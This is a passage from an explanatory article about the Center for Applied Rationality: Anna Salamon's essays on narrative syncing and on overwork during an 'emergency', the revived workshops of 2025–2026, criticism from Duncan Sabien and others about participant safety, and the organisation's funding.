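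Some commenters thought she was being too hard on CFAR. One said it had made quite a lot of progress and partly blamed Berkeley, which he thought was excellent for raising money and seeking influence but maybe bad for developing rationality. Salamon agreed that CFAR had done some good, saying that people at its workshops often became more reflective and more able to make choices for at least four days, and to a lesser extent for several months.

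Another commenter compared combining a rationality camp with an AI safety camp to mixing oxygen with hydrogen, because AI safety has no short feedback loops. Salamon replied that more basic questions, such as what intelligence is, sometimes give usable feedback. She still thought the two subjects could go very well together if teachers kept their motives pure, though her essay makes that seem difficult.

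Someone else had hoped for "rationality trials", challenges that would be hard to game and would carry over to real life. A commenter who knew CFAR well knew of no sustained attempt to create them, and had the impression that many people had looked at the problem briefly, decided it was hard, and moved on. Good tests may well have been too hard to create, but CFAR needed them more than it needed another technique.

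### Narrative syncing

In *Narrative Syncing* (2022), Salamon discussed a smaller problem she had often met at AIRCS. She used "narrative syncing" for sentences meant mainly to get a group to think or talk about something in the same way. "Colloquium is at 3pm on Wednesdays" is narrative syncing if the speaker is setting up the colloquium. "It will probably rain tomorrow" is not, because the group's agreement doesn't affect the weather. She was concerned about rules that sound like information, but had no objection to groups making rules.

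Alec, a composite of several participants, asks CFAR's president what career he should choose if he wants to help with AI risk. If she says she isn't really sure, and that no career she knows of comes with a reasonable guarantee of helping, he gets frustrated and wonders why he signed up. If she tells him to study machine learning and apply to safety organisations, he is satisfied, but she feels "vaguely dirty". She eventually decides that Alec wanted to know which careers would make the community accept him as a real member.

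If she could have the conversation again, she would tell Alec that the group tries not to have an approved answer and that her own views might change. Otherwise he could mistake a belief required for membership for evidence about AI, and anyone who disagreed might feel they had to keep quiet.

One commenter thought this kind of ambiguity was uncommon and not very interesting. If you ask the players at a go club how to get stronger, their advice will improve your game and also help you fit in. Their advice does both because you can test it by playing. Alec had no way to test the advice he got, so he could easily fit in without helping anyone.

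Another commenter thought Salamon had misread Alec, who saw himself as a follower and wanted someone he trusted to tell him what to do. In the discussion, she suggested looking for pressure not to disagree. She had talked to chief executives who felt they had to profess beliefs that would give their company a positive vision, and who found this difficult. She later decided the concept described such behaviour only from the outside and missed the sincere commitment behind some of it, which she called "believing in".

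### What an emergency justifies

The third essay, *What should you change in response to an “emergency”?* (2022), was about overwork. In CFAR's 2025 fundraising post, Salamon recalled being scared about AI risk all the time and wrote that many of the staff had worked 60 hours a week or more.

She argued that how to respond to an emergency depends on how long it will last and whether you know what to do. Skipping a night's sleep makes sense if you have five hours to deal with something, but not if you have a year. If you will lose your home unless you pay the mortgage, working long hours in a mind-numbing job may be worth it. But if you don't know what would help, you should usually protect your general abilities, since you can't tell which of them you will need.

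Salamon put AI risk in the second category. She wouldn't have been too surprised if the most dangerous period was a couple of years away or more than thirty, and she thought people poorly understood how to get through it. So she wanted those working on the problem to keep up their friendships and serious hobbies, and to learn plenty of science outside AI. Many people had told her that they had lost the ability to have serious hobbies because of effective altruism or AI safety.

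Buck Shlegeris, who had recruited for MIRI, tentatively disagreed. He argued that some people are good enough to hire if they work obsessively for 60 hours a week, but not if they work 35. He thought it might be worth it for such a person to try even if they burn out and leave the field for good, especially if many others will be available to do the work later. Salamon agreed that obsessive work would probably produce more if everything depended on one engineering project over the next year or two.

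She didn't think the world was like that. New staff become more useful with experience, and projects are also short of managers, so an extra person who is barely good enough to hire adds little. The work also needs people who notice when a plan has stopped making sense, and she expected people working 35 hours a week to do this more often than people working 60. In 2009 she had told herself she could cut corners because she only needed to work hard for five years, maybe ten, but thirteen years later she still thought she was needed.

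Rob Bensinger of MIRI loved the essay but disliked the habit of treating AI and daily life as separate worlds. He thought that parents who want their children to grow up have an ordinary reason to worry about AI, and that many people needed to hear that they were asking too little of themselves. Salamon agreed that there is only one world, but warned that people can agree to a plan in words without accepting it at a deeper level.

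She gave herself as an example. Around 2016 she had put off an important personal goal because of AI risk, after trying every technique she knew for checking whether she really accepted the decision. Most of the people she consulted, then and a few years later, thought the decision was fine, but she became depressed and found it hard to care about anything. Bensinger said this moved him towards her view. It also counts against the techniques, because the person who knew them best had used them and still not foreseen the problem.

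A commenter called steven0461 asked why an hour of Egyptology or motorcycle repair should do more good than another hour of thinking about AI. The essay doesn't really answer this. Not knowing what will help is a good reason to keep a range of abilities, but it isn't a way to choose which ones or how much time to give them.

### Four workshops near Prague

CFAR did, however, announce four workshops for that autumn, to run from 29 September to 21 November in a Czech village about 90 minutes from Prague. Associates of CFAR led the project with a couple of its core staff. Attendance was free, partly because the format was experimental and partly because the organisers didn't want to treat the workshop as a product. Instead of asking participants to list their problems, or "bugs", as CFAR usually had, the new team would ask them what they wanted and how they could move towards it. The workshops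 would also cover the limits of being more productive.

The announcement revived an old argument. One critic thought CFAR's past safeguarding failures should disqualify it from running intensive residential events, however candidly it had admitted them, and urged people not to go. Another reader had attended about five years earlier, still found the lessons useful at work, and recommended the workshops to people who were doing reasonably well. Someone replying from CFAR's side pointed out that it had given up programmes for minors, but added that adults shouldn't count on it for a particularly careful or safe environment.

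One of the leaders promised to reduce the risks as far as the team reasonably could. A reader then asked what safeguards existed, such as a code of conduct or named people to handle concerns. The question was sensible, because adults can't decide whether to accept a risk without knowing what protection they will have.

The organisers thought workshops in California in spring 2023 were more likely than ever, but didn't promise any. CFAR didn't restart regular workshops until November 2025. A large part of the reason was probably that a workshop now needed somebody who badly wanted to run it, and free workshops brought in no fees.

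In the 2025 post for CFAR, Salamon wrote that she had hesitated mainly because she was unsure whether CFAR could stop trying to do things "to" its guests. At the old workshops, she had paid most attention to people who might do good work on AI safety, give money or spread CFAR's ideas. She had been too tired to care much about what the others could teach her.

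## What did CFAR restart in 2025, and is it still about AI safety?

CFAR restarted in June 2025 with a small trial. Davis Kingsley, a CFAR instructor, saw that Arbor Summer Camp in Berkeley was looking for sessions and considered teaching a few rationality classes there. Other instructors joined him, and the plan grew into a three-day "mini-workshop" (Kingsley, 2025, *New CFAR workshop pilot program*). It cost $500, and about half the material was new. Staff also tested exercises on volunteers in online sessions, and Salamon reported that most of the new ideas flopped.

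On 25 September, Salamon announced two pilot workshops, one in California from 5 to 9 November and one near Austin, Texas, from 21 to 25 January 2026. Both took place. CFAR expected to run about four workshops in 2026, but the next one it scheduled after January was for 30 September to 4 October, in the San Francisco Bay Area.

The autumn workshop very probably went ahead. On 3 December 2026, *Upcoming CFAR Workshop* (Kingsley and pregreene, 2026) announced another for 23 to 27 March 2027 and compared it to "other workshops we've been running recently". In June, Kingsley and pregreene had compared the autumn workshop only to the two held in late 2025 and early 2026. The December post gives no details of how the autumn workshop went.

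### The new workshop

The format has hardly changed. Each workshop takes about 25 participants, and roughly two thirds of the material comes from the old workshops, including trigger-action planning. The first half is packed with classes. In the second half, staff help people fit the techniques into their ordinary lives.

Most of the new third concerns what Salamon calls "who-ness". She thinks a person is far larger than anyone's picture of them and depends on knowledge and habits they developed themselves, which a technique can easily damage. There are classes on pride in craftsmanship and on where people get the energy for difficult work. Another uses the economist Friedrich Hayek's account of how an economy combines scattered knowledge as a metaphor for the mind. Salamon wanted the whole thing to feel like a hobbyist convention, with guests bringing their own ideas.

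CFAR still wants people to form true beliefs. It used to help them pursue whatever goals they stated, but Salamon told a commenter in December that it now works more with what they take pride in and what gives them energy. She also said she no longer liked internal double crux, the exercise she had once used to help persuade people that AI risk was real.

All the instructors now work very part-time. Salamon thinks this is healthier for them than the old full-time jobs. She also thinks that staff who don't depend on CFAR for their income or sense of purpose will find it easier to ask whether it should close.

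Participants pay between $2,000 and $5,000 depending on income, and can ask for a refund if, two weeks after getting home, they don't think the workshop was worth it. CFAR charged $3,900 from 2012 to 2020. Salamon put $3,900 in 2012 at roughly $5,500 in today's money, so even the top rate is a little lower than the 2012 fee in real terms.

A participant who flew from Australia to the Austin workshop described it in *My experience of the 2025 CFAR Workshop* (2026). Classes took up about six hours a day, in groups of six to ten. The participant's favourite classes began with 20 minutes of practical examples, then 40 minutes of practice in pairs with a worksheet. One class covered question substitution, or answering an easier question than the one you meant to ask. The participant realised they had been judging other people's happiness by imagining their own mind in the same situation.

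The participant didn't understand some of the more theoretical classes. In a reply under *My experience of the 2025 CFAR Workshop*, they said they still didn't really understand who-ness, although some of the more experienced rationalists had enjoyed it.

The biggest practical gain came from an activity called Questing, in which one person works on a problem while a partner helps. The participant saved at least 20 hours on a research project by talking to instructors. They admitted they could probably have got the same advice elsewhere, and that after a day of flights the trip might still have been a net loss.

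The participant had been impressed by a 2015 survey of 135 CFAR alumni, which found that their work satisfaction had risen by 0.36 standard deviations. The participant compared this favourably with antidepressants, which typically beat a placebo by about 0.3. A commenter pointed out that the survey had no control group, and the participant conceded the point. In December, Salamon wrote that CFAR likes data but that randomised trials haven't verified most of what it teaches.

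### CFAR's aims and Salamon's motives

AI safety is no longer CFAR's purpose. In CFAR's December 2025 fundraising post, Salamon wrote that the organisation doesn't work backwards from the goals of making AI go better, recruiting people to AI safety or persuading them to act on AI policy. On its website, CFAR (2025) describes a place for "rationality hobbyists" to practise better ways of thinking, and doesn't mention AI.

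Salamon wrote that her own motives "do and don't relate to AI safety". She called the matter complicated and promised a separate post about it. She did mention one hope, that people who get used to relying on their own judgement might do less to enable AI companies.

The workshops could affect AI without anyone at CFAR intending it. In a comment on the September announcement, one former participant wrote that a workshop ten years earlier had finally got them to study how to contribute to AI capabilities, which they now regretted. They feared that most ways of making people more effective end up helping the AI researchers who worry least about catastrophe. This is one person's story, but CFAR still draws many of its participants from a community that is heavily involved in AI. CFAR also has less reason to find out whether its graduates make AI safer or more dangerous, now that it has given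 up AI safety as a goal.

Another reader asked in September whether the workshops had values of their own that AI wouldn't be allowed to override. The principles Salamon published in December nearly answer this. The most important is that nobody should make large sacrifices for CFAR because of distant benefits they can't check. Staff should find that the work leaves their own lives better, or at least no worse. Participants should try a technique because it makes sense to them and keep it only if they like the results.

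She compared this to learning chess. If you play the moves that look good to you, your opponent will show you where you went wrong, but you learn less from playing a friend's moves because you had no reasons of your own for them. She also worried that people who let instructors tell them what to do with their minds because it would "help with AI risk somehow" might later defer to a cult leader in the same way.

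Salamon intends to close CFAR if it can't keep to this principle. But the principles aren't promises, and she plans to review them every three months and say publicly if she changes her mind.

### Was November different?

Salamon wrote in December that the old habit of ranking guests by how useful they were to AI safety had spread to the alumni and narrowed their community. Many guests had come so that CFAR could make them more rational and therefore better effective altruists, and CFAR often wanted this too. She also thought she and her colleagues had claimed more authority about how to think than they deserved.

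Her new rule is to work hard at changing someone only if she can work equally hard at listening and letting them change her. She thought the November workshop had met this standard and marked the problem as "looks solved".

Her evidence was mostly about how people felt. She was relaxed around the participants, and the instructors enjoyed reading the exit surveys instead of feeling jostled by them. More guests than usual remarked on how friendly rationalists were in person. Questing ranked first in the survey, although similar activities in the past had left many people feeling hurried or attacked.

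Salamon also reported that her fellow instructor Jack Carroll had liked the participants for the first time instead of feeling "at war". When a reader found this sad, Carroll replied that he had been exaggerating. He had always liked the participants in many ways, but he used to feel he had to represent CFAR and its skills, and he hid from people outside class whenever he could. In November he no longer felt he was selling anything. He added that his social anxiety had gone down.

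Salamon thought a large part of what had gone wrong was how staff felt about their guests, so how they feel now is relevant. But these are impressions from one workshop, reported by people who badly wanted it to be different. They can't show whether guests deferred to the instructors less, or whether the change will last once the staff are tired again.

A commenter who had attended a joint CFAR and MIRI workshop in 2018 doubted that CFAR could easily avoid doing things "to" people when designated teachers have a few days with students they may never see again. Salamon answered that a teacher can pass on a tradition without treating students as objects to fix. This is surely possible, but a short residential course makes it harder.

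### Duncan Sabien's warning

The strongest criticism came from Duncan Sabien, a former curriculum director who wrote CFAR's handbook and left in 2019. Replying to the September announcement, he wrote that he would strongly discourage his friends and family from going. He thought people at these workshops were vulnerable because they spent days away from home rethinking their goals and habits, under instructors with clearly higher status. He didn't trust some of the current staff to look after them.

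Sabien said he had directly observed that certain staff members often had other agendas, some of them undisclosed, which could put a participant's interests second, third or lower. He estimated that this hadn't been a problem for at least 95% of participants. Salamon counted about 1,800 attendees at CFAR's longer events, so by Sabien's estimate it could have been a problem for up to about 90 of them.

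He expected Salamon to say that the staff had recognised their mistakes, and explained in advance why this wouldn't reassure him. He thought some of the staff had kept failing at the same thing, in a new way each time, after supposedly fixing it.

Salamon rejected the accusation. She said that she and her colleagues had always felt a duty of care and followed the ordinary rules for treating people decently. She did regret how CFAR had shaped the thinking of groups, and of individuals who became involved with them.

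Alongside her denial, she said she suspected that a number of past participants had suffered damage to their skills or outlook that was hard for anyone to notice. She expected this to happen again, though she hoped less often. She also admitted she had hurt people by trying to talk to parts of their minds that couldn't cope with outside pressure. She said most of these cases didn't involve participants in mainline workshops, and many involved people desperate to matter to AI safety. She still thought the workshops had probably been good for people on the whole.

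Others agreed with parts of the criticism. A commenter called Tsvi wasn't sure how much he agreed with Sabien. He thought CFAR had often been very helpful, but had also fairly often damaged people's thinking because it didn't let newcomers help shape the group's story about itself. He compared the problem to whack-a-mole because fixing particular issues never reached the cause. The former AIRCS worker who remembered no mistreatment at those workshops said Salamon's account broadly matched their experience.

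Neither side documented enough to settle the dispute. Sabien described no incident and named no one. When a reader warned that this would leave an "unanswerable miasma" over CFAR, he said he was being as specific as he could under constraints he wished he didn't have. He had not been in contact with the organisation since 2019 and made no confident prediction about the new workshops.

Salamon was a reliable source on what she had told participants, but much less so on her colleagues' motives. When a commenter pointed out that people who disclose a conflict of interest usually remain just as biased, she agreed that this might be true and said she didn't consider first-person judgements of intent reliable.

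Sabien was right that having many satisfied alumni can't rule out harm to a few. But someone deciding whether to attend still has to rely mainly on people they trust.

CFAR doesn't promise to treat safety and vetting "as a maximum priority" either. Salamon listed this among the principles that people might wrongly assume it has. She also disclosed that CFAR was considering bringing back its co-founder Valentine Smith as workshop staff, seven years after it said publicly that he would have no further staff or volunteer role. She had worked closely with him for two years at a CFAR spin-off and found it comfortable and wholesome. She announced his possible return in a fundraising post so that anyone who objected could decline to give.

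### Mania and psychosis

The September announcement advised people with a history of mania or psychosis to stay away, or at least to talk to their psychiatrist first. One reader was appalled that the community took this so calmly. They argued that psychosis is a failure to tell what is real, so a workshop on thinking clearly should make it less likely.

Salamon responded that, among the roughly 1,800 attendees, she knew of two who had a full manic or psychotic episode during a workshop or shortly afterwards. One was an early participant who had had a milder episode a couple of years before. The other, in about 2018, had taken cannabis from another participant during an exercise in doing uncomfortable things, and may also have had a milder episode before. For comparison, she knew of one case among people who had been accepted and had committed to coming but hadn't yet attended, and that person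 cancelled because of it.

The comparison is sensible because people who have signed up for a workshop should resemble those who go, but there are far too few cases to draw a conclusion. Two cases in 1,800 is a rate of one in 900, with a 95% confidence interval from about one in 7,000 to one in 250. Salamon also didn't say how many people were in the comparison group or how long they typically waited. If they waited two months and she counted only the two weeks after the start of a workshop, one case while waiting would mean a much lower weekly risk than two cases afterwards.

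Salamon could also count only the episodes she had heard about, and CFAR may never learn why someone cancelled or that someone became ill a month after going home. She said she was sharing the data without arguing that the workshops were or weren't risky, and the figures don't support a much stronger claim. The advice to stay away is still sensible, since there are occasional reports of such episodes at meditation retreats and other intensive courses too.

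### Paying for it

When CFAR gave up AI safety as a purpose, it also gave up its best argument to donors. Many participants had also been willing to pay the fee because they saw the workshop as a way to do more good. Salamon no longer promises that it will be. She is wary of donors who expect a proven return in lives saved, and would rather hear from people who like what CFAR is doing and want to watch it closely.

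At the time of the December appeal, CFAR had about $129,000, enough for four months. Its projections for 2026 were roughly as follows.

| Item | Projected net cost in 2026 |
|---|---|
| General administration | $72,000 |
| Bodega Bay venue ($285,000 in costs, $200,000 from outside bookings) | $85,000 |
| Four workshops | $130,600 |
| Curriculum development | $25,000 |
| **Total** | **$312,600** |

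After using up its savings, CFAR would therefore need about $184,000. It asked for $200,000 to get through the year comfortably and set a basic target of $125,000, expecting some additional help from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. CFAR put the net cost of the venue lower, at $20,000 to $50,000, because holding its own programmes there would save it $35,000 to $65,000 compared with renting elsewhere, though those savings don't bring in any cash.

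The workshop figure is based on the November pilot, which lost about $28,400. Four such losses would total $113,600, and most of the other $17,000 is presumably for venue hire in Texas. A workshop with 25 participants paying full price would make a profit, so the losses come from empty places and reduced fees. CFAR was willing to accept these losses for now because it also uses the workshops to develop its material.

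In 2026, Salamon reported on Manifund, a funding site where CFAR had also asked for donations, that the appeal had fallen short. Salamon didn't say by how much, and mentioned only two workshops for the year, in January and September. If each of the two missing workshops would have lost as much as November's, dropping them saved about $57,000 and reduced the amount CFAR needed to around $127,000, very close to its basic target. Salamon didn't say whether money was the reason for dropping them.

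CFAR had raised larger sums shortly before, with $150,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $166,000 from a private donor in mid-2025. One more gift of that size would cover most of a year's deficit, but an organisation that depends on one or two such gifts can't plan far ahead. As a last resort, CFAR could sell the Bodega Bay house, and Salamon thought the proceeds would fund CFAR at its present size for a few years. If the new approach still couldn't support itself, she planned to close CFAR rather than return to the old one.
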